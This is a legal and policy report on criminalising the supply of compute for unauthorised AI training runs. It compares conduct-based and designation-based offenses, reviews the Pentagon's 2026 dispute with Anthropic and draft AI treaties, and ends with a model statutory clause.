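The proposed Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 act so that the bureau could control foreign persons' remote access to restricted items much as it controls exports. The bureau would then have firmer legal authority over rentals, because it could regulate them directly instead of treating a change of customer as a transfer of a chip. It could also control foreign persons' remote access to the data center in Virginia. The bureau would write the detailed rules, so the bill itself would not settle whether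 the controls should depend on recipients or uses.

The House passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed a new version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The bill had evidently not become law before the November rule, since Wiley describes remote access as generally outside the export regulations until then, and Johnson reports that the department relied on the 2018 act. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

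### Objections and replies

Chinese customers have complained most openly. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the rule to leave every Chinese company with less advanced compute and probably to delay Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect plans for data centers abroad. The Chinese government called the rule "economic coercion".

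The rule's supporters see the complaints about lost compute as a sign that it works. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, argued in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had exploited gaps in the controls for years and that the rule would help protect America's lead in AI. Chan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented abroad could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If that is right, a control on shipments alone would miss a large and growing share of that compute.

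Critics also argue that the rule will push China to make its own chips sooner. Lau expects Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the long run. That may be true, but Chinese companies already had strong reasons to develop their own chips, and Alibaba announced its Zhenwu V900 two months before the rule. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, told Chan that Chinese AI firms still depend heavily on Nvidia's most advanced chips. The rule could therefore slow these firms for several years while strengthening their domestic suppliers.

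Operators and cloud firms have until January 19, 2027 to comment. Morrison Foerster suggests that they address the threshold and the rules for adding up linked sites, and advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers. Separation would cost money because operators keep fewer chips idle when they can move work freely between customers. The firm had also reported that industry and allied governments protested an earlier worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. In May 2025, the government announced that it would not enforce the scheme, and the new rule formally repeals it.

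The way the government made the rule may also attract criticism. It issued the rule without first asking for comments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The bureau defends the substance of the rule by saying that it brings remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips, so that a company cannot rent abroad what it would need a license to import.

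That defense became somewhat weaker in one way and somewhat stronger in another in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against exporting certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Rented chips are harder to describe as an urgent danger when the government will consider allowing outright sales of some chips. But the bureau also reviews rentals case by case, so a Chinese customer that wants chips for a harmless purpose can at least ask for permission under both rules.

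## Could AI developers be designated fairly, and would a list work?

Congress could probably write a fair procedure for listing AI developers, but a fair procedure takes time, and a forbidden training run may last only 90 days. A list would work best against a large, well-known developer and worst against a new company set up for a single run.

### Who decides, and on what finding

Terrorism law lets the Secretary of State decide whom to designate. A cabinet secretary can act fast, but may have an unrelated dispute with the developer. A judge is more independent and can sometimes act quickly too. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, though it ordinarily lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Such an order already binds anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with the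 defendant. A compute statute could build on this by making it a crime to supply compute to a developer while a court order against that developer is in force.

Whoever decides would also need a ground for listing a developer. A past unauthorized training run is the easiest to defend, especially if a court has already convicted the developer. But by then the model exists, and the people responsible may have left.

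Refusal of inspection is easy to prove, and officials would not have to show what happened inside a building they could not enter. The drafters would still have to allow for honest disputes over what inspectors may see. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished hotel owners for refusing to show police their guest registers, because the owners could not have a neutral person review the demand first. A listing for refusal should therefore wait until a judge has upheld the inspection.

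An ongoing unauthorized project is the ground for designation closest to the law's purpose, but it is also the hardest to prove. Officials would often have to rely on a provider's usage records, an employee's report, or software that sometimes mistakes running a chatbot for training a model.

### Does one forbidden project taint a whole company?

Congress based section 2339B on the premise that any contribution to a group tainted by crime helps it commit more. That is plausible for a group that runs clinics and plants bombs for the same cause. It is less plausible for a developer that exceeds a training limit, because millions of customers may use its models to write code or translate letters, and a single team may have carried out the forbidden run.

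The premise is still partly right, because income from lawful products pays for research. Suppose the developer in the chatbot example pays the full $1.44 million for its 1,000 chips and collects $2 million from the chatbot's users. Ignoring other costs, it ends the month $560,000 richer, enough to buy 280,000 unrestricted GPU-hours at $2 each. The rental has helped the forbidden work even though the provider gave no discount and the developer freed none of its own chips.

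But the taint argument applies to users too. Under a faithful copy of section 2339B, anyone who knowingly paid a listed developer $20 a month for its chatbot would be committing a felony. Congress could limit the offense to compute, but it would then need a reason other than taint to punish the developer's suppliers and not its customers. The better reason is that a large training run cannot go ahead without a great many chips.

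A company can also stop offending much faster than an armed group. New managers could end the run, delete the model and let inspectors in within a week. Most of the leading developers outside China are American, so a useful list would raise the question the Supreme Court left open in *Humanitarian Law Project*, whether Congress may extend the material-support ban to domestic organizations.

### Notice and evidence

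The US government has used sanctions law against domestic organizations, and courts have not always upheld its actions. KindHearts was an Ohio charity that raised money for relief work abroad. In February 2006 the Treasury froze the charity's assets, about $1 million, while investigating whether it supported Hamas. The Treasury later provisionally decided to designate KindHearts as a terrorist organization but never made the designation final.

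In August 2009, three and a half years after the freeze, Judge James Carr ruled in *KindHearts v. Geithner* that the Treasury had violated the Constitution. He held that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, so the government needed probable cause and a warrant. He also found that the Treasury had failed to tell KindHearts promptly what it was accused of or give it a meaningful chance to answer. The government had argued that a freeze is not a seizure, a view some earlier courts had accepted, and that money could disappear while officials waited. The Ninth Circuit later agreed with Carr in *Al Haramain* that a warrant was needed. KindHearts still gained little in practice, because under a settlement it gave away its remaining money and closed.

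A ban on new compute rentals takes nothing the developer owns, so the Fourth Amendment ruling might not apply. The ruling might apply if the law also required cloud firms to lock the developer out of its stored models and data.

The due-process ruling carries over more easily, and a recent case strengthens it. The Pentagon publishes a yearly list of "Chinese military companies", and listed companies are ineligible for certain federal contracts and grants. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, sued over its listing. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) held for the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before the listing became final. He took the rule from the court's decisions on foreign terrorist organizations. Hesai did not have to show that its response would have changed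 the outcome.

Being listed under a compute statute would harm a developer far more than losing access to federal contracts, so courts would probably demand at least as much of the government. They would have reason to, since in another case over the same list, a trial judge found all three of the Pentagon's reasons for designating the drug-research company WuXi AppTec factually deficient, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). In August 2026, he temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing the designation.

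The Pentagon argued in *Hesai* that advance notice would let companies move assets into new entities and conceal who owned them. The judges were not persuaded, because the Pentagon had not explained why Hesai in particular would do this, and Hesai already knew the Pentagon was interested in it. But they accepted that officials can sometimes act before giving notice, and cited a case about a yacht that its owners could have sailed away.

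A training run in progress looks more like the yacht. A developer with 30 days to reply could complete a third of a 90-day run before the official decided. A short court-ordered pause with a hearing at the end would protect both sides better than a month's notice or no notice at all.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government tried to cut off Anthropic, an American AI developer. The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for the company. Anthropic had let the military use its Claude models since 2024, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 24, Secretary Pete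 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use a different law to force it to provide its services.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic and hold Pentagon contracts, so read literally, the announcement would have cut off much of Anthropic's compute. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the announcement.

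Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, which let the department exclude a risky supplier from its sensitive systems. Neither law makes it a crime to supply the company. Anthropic contested one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit. A company has 60 days to seek review there under a 2018 act, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026).

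Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and issued her final ruling on August 27. She held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given it no chance to respond first. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. The department based its case on a four-page memo by its own negotiator, who warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during military operations. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach its models once the military has deployed them. The day after the designation, the negotiator emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close".

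The department's defenders see it as a buyer protecting itself. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the other designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 act covers. The two judges in the majority had signaled their view at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one worried that the model was unpredictable and the other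 called it a "fundamental black box".

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words point to a narrower set of threats. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists it as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018.

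The two decisions do not strictly conflict. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports that the government stressed that the designations rest on different statutes, with different scopes and procedures. The majority's reasoning is also strongest when applied to a purchaser, which, as Lin agreed, need not buy software it distrusts. It is a much weaker reason to forbid everyone else to sell to the company.

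If Congress let an official list any developer that "poses a risk", a court following the D.C. Circuit majority might uphold almost any listing, because almost every advanced model is unpredictable. If the law instead required a finding that the developer had performed more than 10^26 operations without a permit, judges could check a specific fact, and it would be harder to list a company for what its chief executive had told a newspaper.

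Procedural safeguards offer less protection than they seem to unless a court can enforce them quickly. Under the law in the California case, Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered. He sent the committees six identical letters that didn't discuss any. Anthropic got its first injunction 27 days after the announcement, while KindHearts waited more than three years for its ruling.

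### Getting off the list

The best-known fight to get off a sanctions list began in October 2001, when a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets, as UN rules required. He did not see the evidence, and the UN offered him no independent body to complain to.

In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he had been unable to defend himself or get effective court review. The EU then sent him a brief summary of the UN committee's reasons and kept him on its list. In July 2013 the court ruled for him again, holding that at least one of the stated reasons must have a sufficiently solid factual basis and finding that none did.

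European governments and institutions had objected that UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, and that close review by regional courts would undermine a system that depends on every country acting together. A treaty against unauthorized training runs would face the same problem, because a developer cleared by Europe's courts could rent chips there. But the court did not stop the EU from applying UN listings. It asked for reasons that somebody could check, and it allowed for evidence that only the judges would see.

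Partly in response to such cases, the Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson in December 2009 to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, questions the petitioner and makes a recommendation. Since 2011, a name recommended for removal comes off the list after 60 days unless every member of the committee agrees to keep it or a member refers the matter to the full Council. The UN removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review, and most completed petitions have ended in removal. But the Ombudsperson cannot force governments to share intelligence, and critics complain that short contracts leave the Ombudsperson too dependent on the UN administration.

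Anthropic's route was less independent, since it involved asking the Pentagon to reconsider its own decision. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon upheld the designation in early June.

A compute list could borrow the Ombudsperson's default, so that a name would be removed unless officials produced new evidence, perhaps every six months. Developers could also earn removal in a way that armed groups cannot, by deleting the forbidden model and opening their computer logs to inspectors, although inspectors could not be certain that nobody had kept a copy.

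### New names, new owners and late listings

Listed groups often change their names. Al-Nusra, the Syrian group that Lafarge paid, renamed itself in 2016 and merged with others to form Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham in January 2017. The State Department did not add the new name to al-Nusra's listing until May 2018. A listed company can also keep its name and avoid restrictions through subsidiaries that officials have overlooked. The Commerce Department put the Chinese server maker Inspur on its Entity List in March 2023, but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

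Ownership rules close part of this gap. The Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not listed. The Pentagon's ban on contracts with Chinese military companies extends to businesses they control. But a listed developer could give 51 percent of a new company to friendly investors and stay in charge informally. The new company mainly needs the old one's engineers and a copy of its model, which is only a file. Congress could therefore define a successor by its staff and models as well as its ownership. That would catch more evasion, but a provider would find it much harder to trace the origin of a customer's model than to look up the customer's shareholders.

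Delay is a harder problem, because officials cannot list a developer they have not yet noticed. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) explains that the Pentagon must update that list at least once a year. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026), 17 months passed between the last two lists, enough time for five consecutive 90-day training runs. A faster system would still lag. If software flagged a 90-day run on day 5, investigators took 30 days to confirm it, and the developer had 14 days to answer, the listing would take effect on day 49, with more than half of the run complete. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so the run could resume elsewhere from the last saved copy.

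The size of the largest runs makes up for some of this. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 33,000 chips that could perform 10^26 operations in 90 days would cost about $143 million. Few providers could fill that order, and a month-old company that placed it would attract questions even if it was not on a list. Evasion would be far easier for the smaller runs that a ban on reinforcement learning might cover, since a run the size of Qwen-CUA would cost about $123,000.

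### Providers that turn away lawful customers

Public lists are partly meant to deter people from dealing with those named. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia compared the Chinese military list, which Congress created partly to warn others away, to a scarlet letter. Suppliers may then refuse business that the law allows, because refusing loses them one customer, while guessing wrong risks much more.

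Something like this happened to Anthropic within four weeks. More than 100 business customers contacted it, worried about the consequences of dealing with it, and military contractors began looking for ways to drop Claude. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stood.

Yet the government told Lin's court that the formal designation was narrow. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government said contractors could keep using Claude for other federal or commercial work. Not everyone who dropped Anthropic was over-complying, since Hegseth's announcement had barred all business with the company and the president's order covered the Food and Drug Administration. The government also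 pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew that spring, though by then the injunction was in force. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the September ruling leaves contractors less sure of what counts as a risk.

Charities have had this problem for longer. In 2017 the Charity & Security Network, which represents nonprofits and campaigns on the issue, published a survey of American charities that work abroad. About two-thirds reported trouble with their banks, most commonly delayed transfers, higher fees and demands for extra paperwork. Roughly 6 percent had lost an account. Most of these charities had no connection to any listed group, but the survey could not show how much of the trouble came from the terrorism laws. In a 2023 report, the Treasury attributed such refusals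 largely to profit, because checking a risky customer can cost a bank more than the account earns.

Compute providers might make the same calculation and turn away a university laboratory that wanted eight chips rather than pay to check it. They might also refuse start-ups that had taken investment from a listed developer or hired its former engineers. These customers would have fewer alternatives than a charity that loses its bank, because a handful of firms own most of the rentable chips.

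A precise list should cause less of this than a vague one. If the offense covered only named developers and companies they own or control, a provider could check whether a new customer was covered. If it also covered anyone the provider knew to have the traits that justify listing, cautious lawyers would again have to guess who qualified. Congress could add a defense for providers that had made specified checks, and exempt rentals too small to matter to a forbidden training run. It should also allow a grace period, even though the developer could keep training during it. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to stop using Claude after calling it a risk to national security, and a hospital that relied on a listed developer's model would also need time to switch.

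## How would each offense decide realistic cases, and can the two be combined?

Under a designation-based offense, a company that knowingly rents chips to a listed developer for weather forecasts would be guilty, while one that knowingly supplies a forbidden training run by a developer not yet listed would not. A conduct-based offense would reverse both results. Neither offense does much about suppliers that avoid learning the facts that would make them guilty. A law that combined the two could correct most of these outcomes, and some existing weapons and financing statutes already combine them in ways drafters could borrow.

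### Six sales

Suppose federal law requires a permit for any training run above 10^26 operations, and an official keeps a list of developers that have broken the rule. One version of the supply offense copies section 2339A but also requires that the supplier know the run is unauthorized. The other copies section 2339B and covers only supply to customers on the list. No court has applied either statute to compute in this way, so the outcomes below are this report's predictions.

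- Informed provider: a developer that is on no list rents 1,000 chips for a month. It tells the operator's sales manager that they will do part of a 10^26 run for which it has no permit, and the manager signs the contract.
- Weather rental: a listed developer rents 200 chips for a month under its own name, says it will use them for weather forecasts, and does so.
- Shell company: the former finance director of a listed developer sets up a new firm, which rents 1,000 chips for the developer's next forbidden run. The operator looks for the firm's name on the list, finds nothing, and believes the firm's story about a chatbot.
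- Careless reseller: a reseller rents 1,000 chips to another front for the same developer. The customer is three weeks old, pays a year in advance and won't say what it is training. A salesman tells a colleague that he doesn't like the deal, but nobody asks the customer anything more.
- Pooled rentals: an unlisted developer rents 1,000 chips from each of 100 operators through 100 subsidiaries and joins them for one forbidden run. Each operator thinks it has a small customer with a lawful project.
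- Hospital chatbot: a cloud firm knowingly rents 300 chips to a listed developer, which uses them only to run a chatbot that helps the staff of 40 hospitals look up drug doses.

| Sale | Conduct-based offense | Designation-based offense | Fact that decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed provider | Guilty | Not guilty | The operator knows about the run, but the developer is not on the list |
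| Weather rental | Not guilty | Guilty | The operator knows the developer is listed, and the chips do only lawful work |
| Shell company | Not guilty | Not guilty | The operator does not know who is behind the firm or what it is training |
| Careless reseller | Probably not guilty | Probably not guilty | The reseller had doubts but took no deliberate step to avoid an answer |
| Pooled rentals | Not guilty | Not guilty | No operator knows about the whole run, and the developer is not on the list |
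| Hospital chatbot | Not guilty | Guilty | The listed developer, not the hospitals, rents the chips |

Small changes in the facts would alter some of these results. If the hospitals rented the 300 chips themselves and installed a copy of the chatbot, the cloud firm would be supplying hospitals, and the designation-based offense would not apply, even though the chips would be doing the same work. If the developer's engineers logged in to maintain the software, it would again be unclear whether the offense applied, because the cloud firm would then be giving a listed developer access to chips that the hospitals were paying for.

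The shell company's operator would be guilty under the designation-based version if its manager recognized the finance director and knew she was acting for her old employer. His belief in the chatbot story would not matter. The finance director is guilty under both versions regardless of what he knew, because her firm passes chips to a listed developer for a run she knows is forbidden. Although the operators and the reseller have the chips, her firm is therefore a supplier too.

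In the reseller's case, the salesman's remark is evidence of suspicion, which falls short of willful blindness. The result might change if a manager who was nearly certain of the truth had ordered the staff not to question the customer.

The informed provider is an easy case only because the customer confided in the person who signed the contract. If the customer had told a support engineer instead, the company's lawyers would argue that no single employee both knew about the run and agreed to supply it. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors combine what different employees knew to decide what the bank knew. The D.C. Circuit declined to take that approach in a 2010 civil fraud case. An engineer who learned about the run and kept the machines working might himself be knowingly providing compute.

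### Who escapes and who is caught

The acquittal of the informed provider is the worst result in the table. The provider knows it is helping with a forbidden run, yet under the designation-based offense it can continue until an official lists the developer, and listing could take more than half of a 90-day run. Prosecutors might instead charge the provider with aiding the run, but accomplice law is poorly suited to a supplier that only wants to be paid.

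The conduct-based offense does not convict the weather and hospital suppliers. Whether that is a failure depends on how much of the developer's own chip time the rentals could free for forbidden work. The hospital rental supplies 216,000 GPU-hours a month. Even if it freed that many hours, they would provide about 3 × 10^23 operations, or 0.3 percent of the permit threshold. That seems a weak reason to imprison a supplier for keeping a hospital's software running.

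These suppliers are partly at fault, because they knew about the listing and dealt with the developer anyway. Like someone who breaks an embargo by selling harmless goods, they ignored a clear rule. But embargoes usually come with licenses for harmless trade, while the licensing power in section 2339B is too narrow to cover a chip rental.

A conduct-based offense would catch few innocent suppliers. The one most likely to be caught is an operator that heard a customer boast about an enormous secret model, took the boast for sales talk, and later faced jurors who knew the model existed.

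Congress could enact both offenses, as it did for terrorism. The government would win the informed provider, weather and hospital cases, so the law would cover the worst supplier but also punish two fairly harmless ones. Congress could instead require proof of both a listed recipient and a known forbidden use. None of the six suppliers would be guilty under that rule, since the only one that knows about the run is dealing with an unlisted developer. Neither approach helps with the shell company, the reseller or the pooled rentals, where the customer succeeds by keeping the supplier ignorant.

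### Statutes on weapons programs and terrorist financing

Section 175 of the federal criminal code punishes anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon, and anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization to do so". The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013) sets the maximum sentence at life. The organization does not have to be on a list. A supplier must know that he is helping and, on the natural reading, what he is helping with. A dealer who sells a fermentation tank to a weapons program, believing the buyer makes yogurt, has not knowingly assisted the program.

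Congress had to deal with equipment that, like chips, has both peaceful and violent uses. In the act that created section 175, it declared that it did not intend to restrict "peaceful scientific research or development". The Congressional Research Service's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* explains that attempting or conspiring to assist a state or organization is also a crime. The attempt and conspiracy offenses matter because "assists" may require more than "provides". A person has arguably not assisted anyone to produce a weapon if production never started, whereas section 2339A expressly covers support for preparation.

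A compute offense modeled on section 175 would decide the six sales the same way as the copy of section 2339A. Its text would be simpler, but it would add little else and would not cover help to a person acting alone. That omission hardly matters for a 10^26 run, which takes about 70 million GPU-hours.

Section 832 is closer to a true combination of the two models. According to the U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions involving nuclear materials*, the offense covers anyone who "knowingly provides material support or resources" to a nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons program "of a foreign terrorist power", and the maximum sentence is 20 years. FindLaw's *Participation in nuclear and weapons of mass destruction threats* defines such a power as a designated foreign terrorist organization or a US-designated state sponsor of terrorism. Prosecutors therefore have to prove both who the recipient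 is and what it is working on.

Under section 832, prosecutors do not have to prove that the support itself would go into a weapon. An engineer who knowingly rents an office to a listed group's weapons program can be liable even if only the program's accountants use it. The section in effect treats the weapons program, rather than the whole organization, as the prohibited recipient.

What the supplier must know about the recipient's status is less clear. Unlike section 2339B, section 832 does not list the kinds of knowledge that are sufficient. Courts would probably require proof that the defendant knew he was supplying a weapons program and knew whose it was. Whether he must also know about the official designation is debatable.

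A compute offense copied from section 832 would punish knowing supply to the unauthorized training program of a listed developer. It would convict none of the six suppliers, for the reason given above. But limiting the offense to support for a program, rather than for a whole organization, suits AI developers better than terrorist groups, because one team may do all the forbidden work. The statutory definition of a nuclear program also includes a "plan" to develop a weapon. With similar wording, prosecutors would not have to prove that a provider knew about a particular training run with a settled size and start date. The weakness is that a developer's teams may share chips, so an operator that supplies only the weather team may still free chips for the training team.

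Section 2339C of the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions against the financing of terrorism*, is conduct-based but handles mixed uses more explicitly than section 2339A. It punishes anyone who "unlawfully and willfully" provides or collects funds, intending or knowing that they "are to be used, in full or in part" to carry out certain terrorist acts. The offense applies even if the funds are never used for such an act. Congress passed the section in 2002 to carry out a treaty, and the maximum sentence is 20 years.

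If a customer openly planned to run a chatbot on 900 rented chips and a forbidden training job on the other 100, the words "in full or in part" would prevent the operator from using the chatbot as a defense. An operator that believed the customer had a permit would have a defense if courts read "willfully" as they do in export cases.

The definition of funds covers "assets of every kind, whether tangible or intangible". Prepaid cloud credits probably qualify, and so does a chip that somebody hands over. An hour's access to a chip in another company's building is more doubtful, because the definition does not mention services.

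Two smaller parts of section 2339C would also be useful in a compute statute. The first sets a separate maximum of ten years in prison for concealing who owns or controls support that someone has given, or will give, to a foreign terrorist organization in violation of section 2339B. Section 2339A also has a concealment offense, but its text does not mention control, which is what a shell company hides. The second makes a company liable for a civil penalty of at least $10,000 if a person responsible for managing it commits the financing offense in that role. A compute statute could likewise treat a firm more harshly if its managers knew about a run than if only a support engineer did.

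### Suppliers in draft AI treaties

A treaty against large training runs would bind governments, and each government would have to decide how to treat private suppliers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably lead to human extinction, has published a full draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, whose members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and allow those between 10^22 and 10^24 only with approval and monitoring. Further training of a model that predates the agreement would be limited to 10^23 operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same numbers for the current draft.

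Limits this low change the assessment of the six sales, because a single operator could supply a whole forbidden run. On the earlier assumptions, a thousand chips perform slightly more than 10^24 operations in a month, and the operator could see from its billing records that the customer had enough chip time for such a run. The same chips would reach the limit on further training of an older model in about three days.

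The draft's rule for chip sales depends on the recipient's country. An international technical body would have to authorize and track every transfer, and it would normally approve transfers to member countries and refuse transfers to nonmembers. The rule doesn't cover rentals, so a customer in a nonmember country could still rent chips located in a member country, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

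A different article bars member governments from assisting prohibited research, such as work on more efficient ways of training general-purpose AI. The barred assistance includes "funding", "hosting" and "providing controlled tools or chips". The commentary gives the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part of the work within its borders.

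That article depends on use, but it addresses governments and does not specify what a private supplier must know. Another article requires each government to enact penalties strong enough to deter people and organizations from doing restricted research, but it does not mention those who only supply the researchers. A government that signed this draft could therefore copy section 2339A, copy section 2339B, or create no supply offense at all, provided it prevented the forbidden training some other way. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 act that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention in US law as a precedent for regulating private companies under a treaty. That act made it a crime to knowingly assist "any person" in violating the ban on chemical weapons, wording that also avoids the gap in section 175 for people acting alone.

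The draft relies mainly on inspection rather than on suppliers' knowledge. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Chips count as one cluster if their users have networked them to work together, so the 100 pooled rentals would be a single cluster even though the operators had never heard of each other. Operators with honest customers would also have inspectors in their buildings.

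The draft also works without a list of forbidden developers. It includes climate modeling in the research that governments should encourage, so a weather rental would remain possible under monitoring. It also requires governments to protect people who report violations, including suppliers, with asylum if necessary. An operator that learned about a forbidden run could therefore report it safely, and a domestic supply offense could reward it for doing so.

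An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would also begin with a ban at 10^24 operations. Governments would regulate any entity "developing or using" systems between 10^21 operations and that limit. A company that only rents out chips arguably does neither, so a country that copied those words into its criminal law might accidentally exclude compute providers.

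### Designs that combine the two offenses

A size threshold would remove many of the harmless cases from a designation-based offense. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) suggest a similar threshold for export controls, under which companies on the Entity List could still rent computing power, but only below a set amount. They would measure that amount in total operations and have the government revise it regularly as training becomes more efficient.

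They oppose a complete ban on cloud access for Chinese customers, partly because a cloud firm can cut a customer off, but nobody can recall an exported chip. They also worry that a ban would cost American cloud firms business. The argument about control also applies to a listed domestic developer, because forcing it off rented chips gives it a reason to buy chips that no outside company can switch off.

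A limit of 100,000 GPU-hours in any 90 days would allow a listed developer to keep about 46 chips running continuously, enough for a modest website assistant. One provider could then free at most 100,000 hours through displacement, about 0.14 percent of the work in a 10^26 run. But the developer could get nearly a million hours by renting just under the limit from each of ten providers. Egan and Heim recognize that providers would have to cooperate with each other and with the government to prevent such evasion. The government could instead give each listed developer a single allowance and let providers check how much of it remained.

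A duty to inquire would cover different cases. Egan and Heim would require providers to collect information about large customers, look for fraud, keep records and report customers that match "high-risk" profiles written by the government. It is difficult to decide how a criminal statute should treat a provider that does not inquire.

Congress could lower the standard for the main offense to "reasonable grounds to believe", the wording it used for harboring terrorists. The careless reseller would then probably be guilty of supplying the forbidden run and face the same sentence as the informed provider. That seems too harsh for a firm that failed to ask questions. Alternatively, Congress could tell juries to presume knowledge whenever a provider had skipped a required check. Courts would probably reject that, since the Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that a judge may not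 instruct jurors to presume a defendant's intent. (The MIRI draft contains a similar presumption, treating unauthorized development beyond its limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. That may work between governments, but an American criminal statute could not safely copy it.) A separate, lesser offense of failing to inquire avoids both problems.

If one law contains several offenses, the penalties should depend on what the supplier knew. A supplier that knows its compute will be misused should face a heavier sentence than one that supplies a listed developer without a license for work it believes is harmless. The second offense is closer to breaching an embargo. The terrorism statutes do the opposite, giving the longer maximum sentence to section 2339B, the designation-based offense.

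With two tiers, prosecutors might also bring the lesser charge in most cases, because proving that a customer was on a list is easier than proving what an operator knew about a training run. They might then charge each month's rental as a separate count, and a judge could impose consecutive sentences that add up to as much prison time as the more serious offense carries. Congress could prevent this by treating a continuing rental as one offense.

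### A model clause

The clause below is this reference's own draft. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which the MIRI draft defines by the number of operations a chip can perform per second, so an hour on a faster chip counts for more.

> (a) Whoever provides compute, knowing or intending that anyone will use any part of it to prepare for or carry out a training run, and knowing that the run is unauthorized, faces up to 15 years in prison.
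>
> (b) Whoever, without a license, provides a listed developer with more than 100,000 H100-equivalent hours in any 90 days, directly or through another person, knowing that the recipient is a listed developer, faces up to 5 years in prison.
>
> (c) Before providing any customer with more than that amount, a compute provider must identify the customer and its owners, ask what the compute is for, and file the answers with the licensing agency. It must ask again within 10 days of learning of any warning sign on the agency's published list. A provider that fails to do so owes up to three times the price of the compute. One that fails willfully faces up to 2 years in prison.
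>
> (d) "Provides" includes continuing a service for more than 3 days after gaining the knowledge that (a) or (b) requires. A provider that is already serving a developer when the agency lists it may continue the same service while the agency considers a license application filed within 14 days.

The informed provider is guilty under (a), whether or not anyone has listed the developer. If the customer had revealed its plan on day 10 of the rental, the operator would have had until day 13 to cut off the customer's access.

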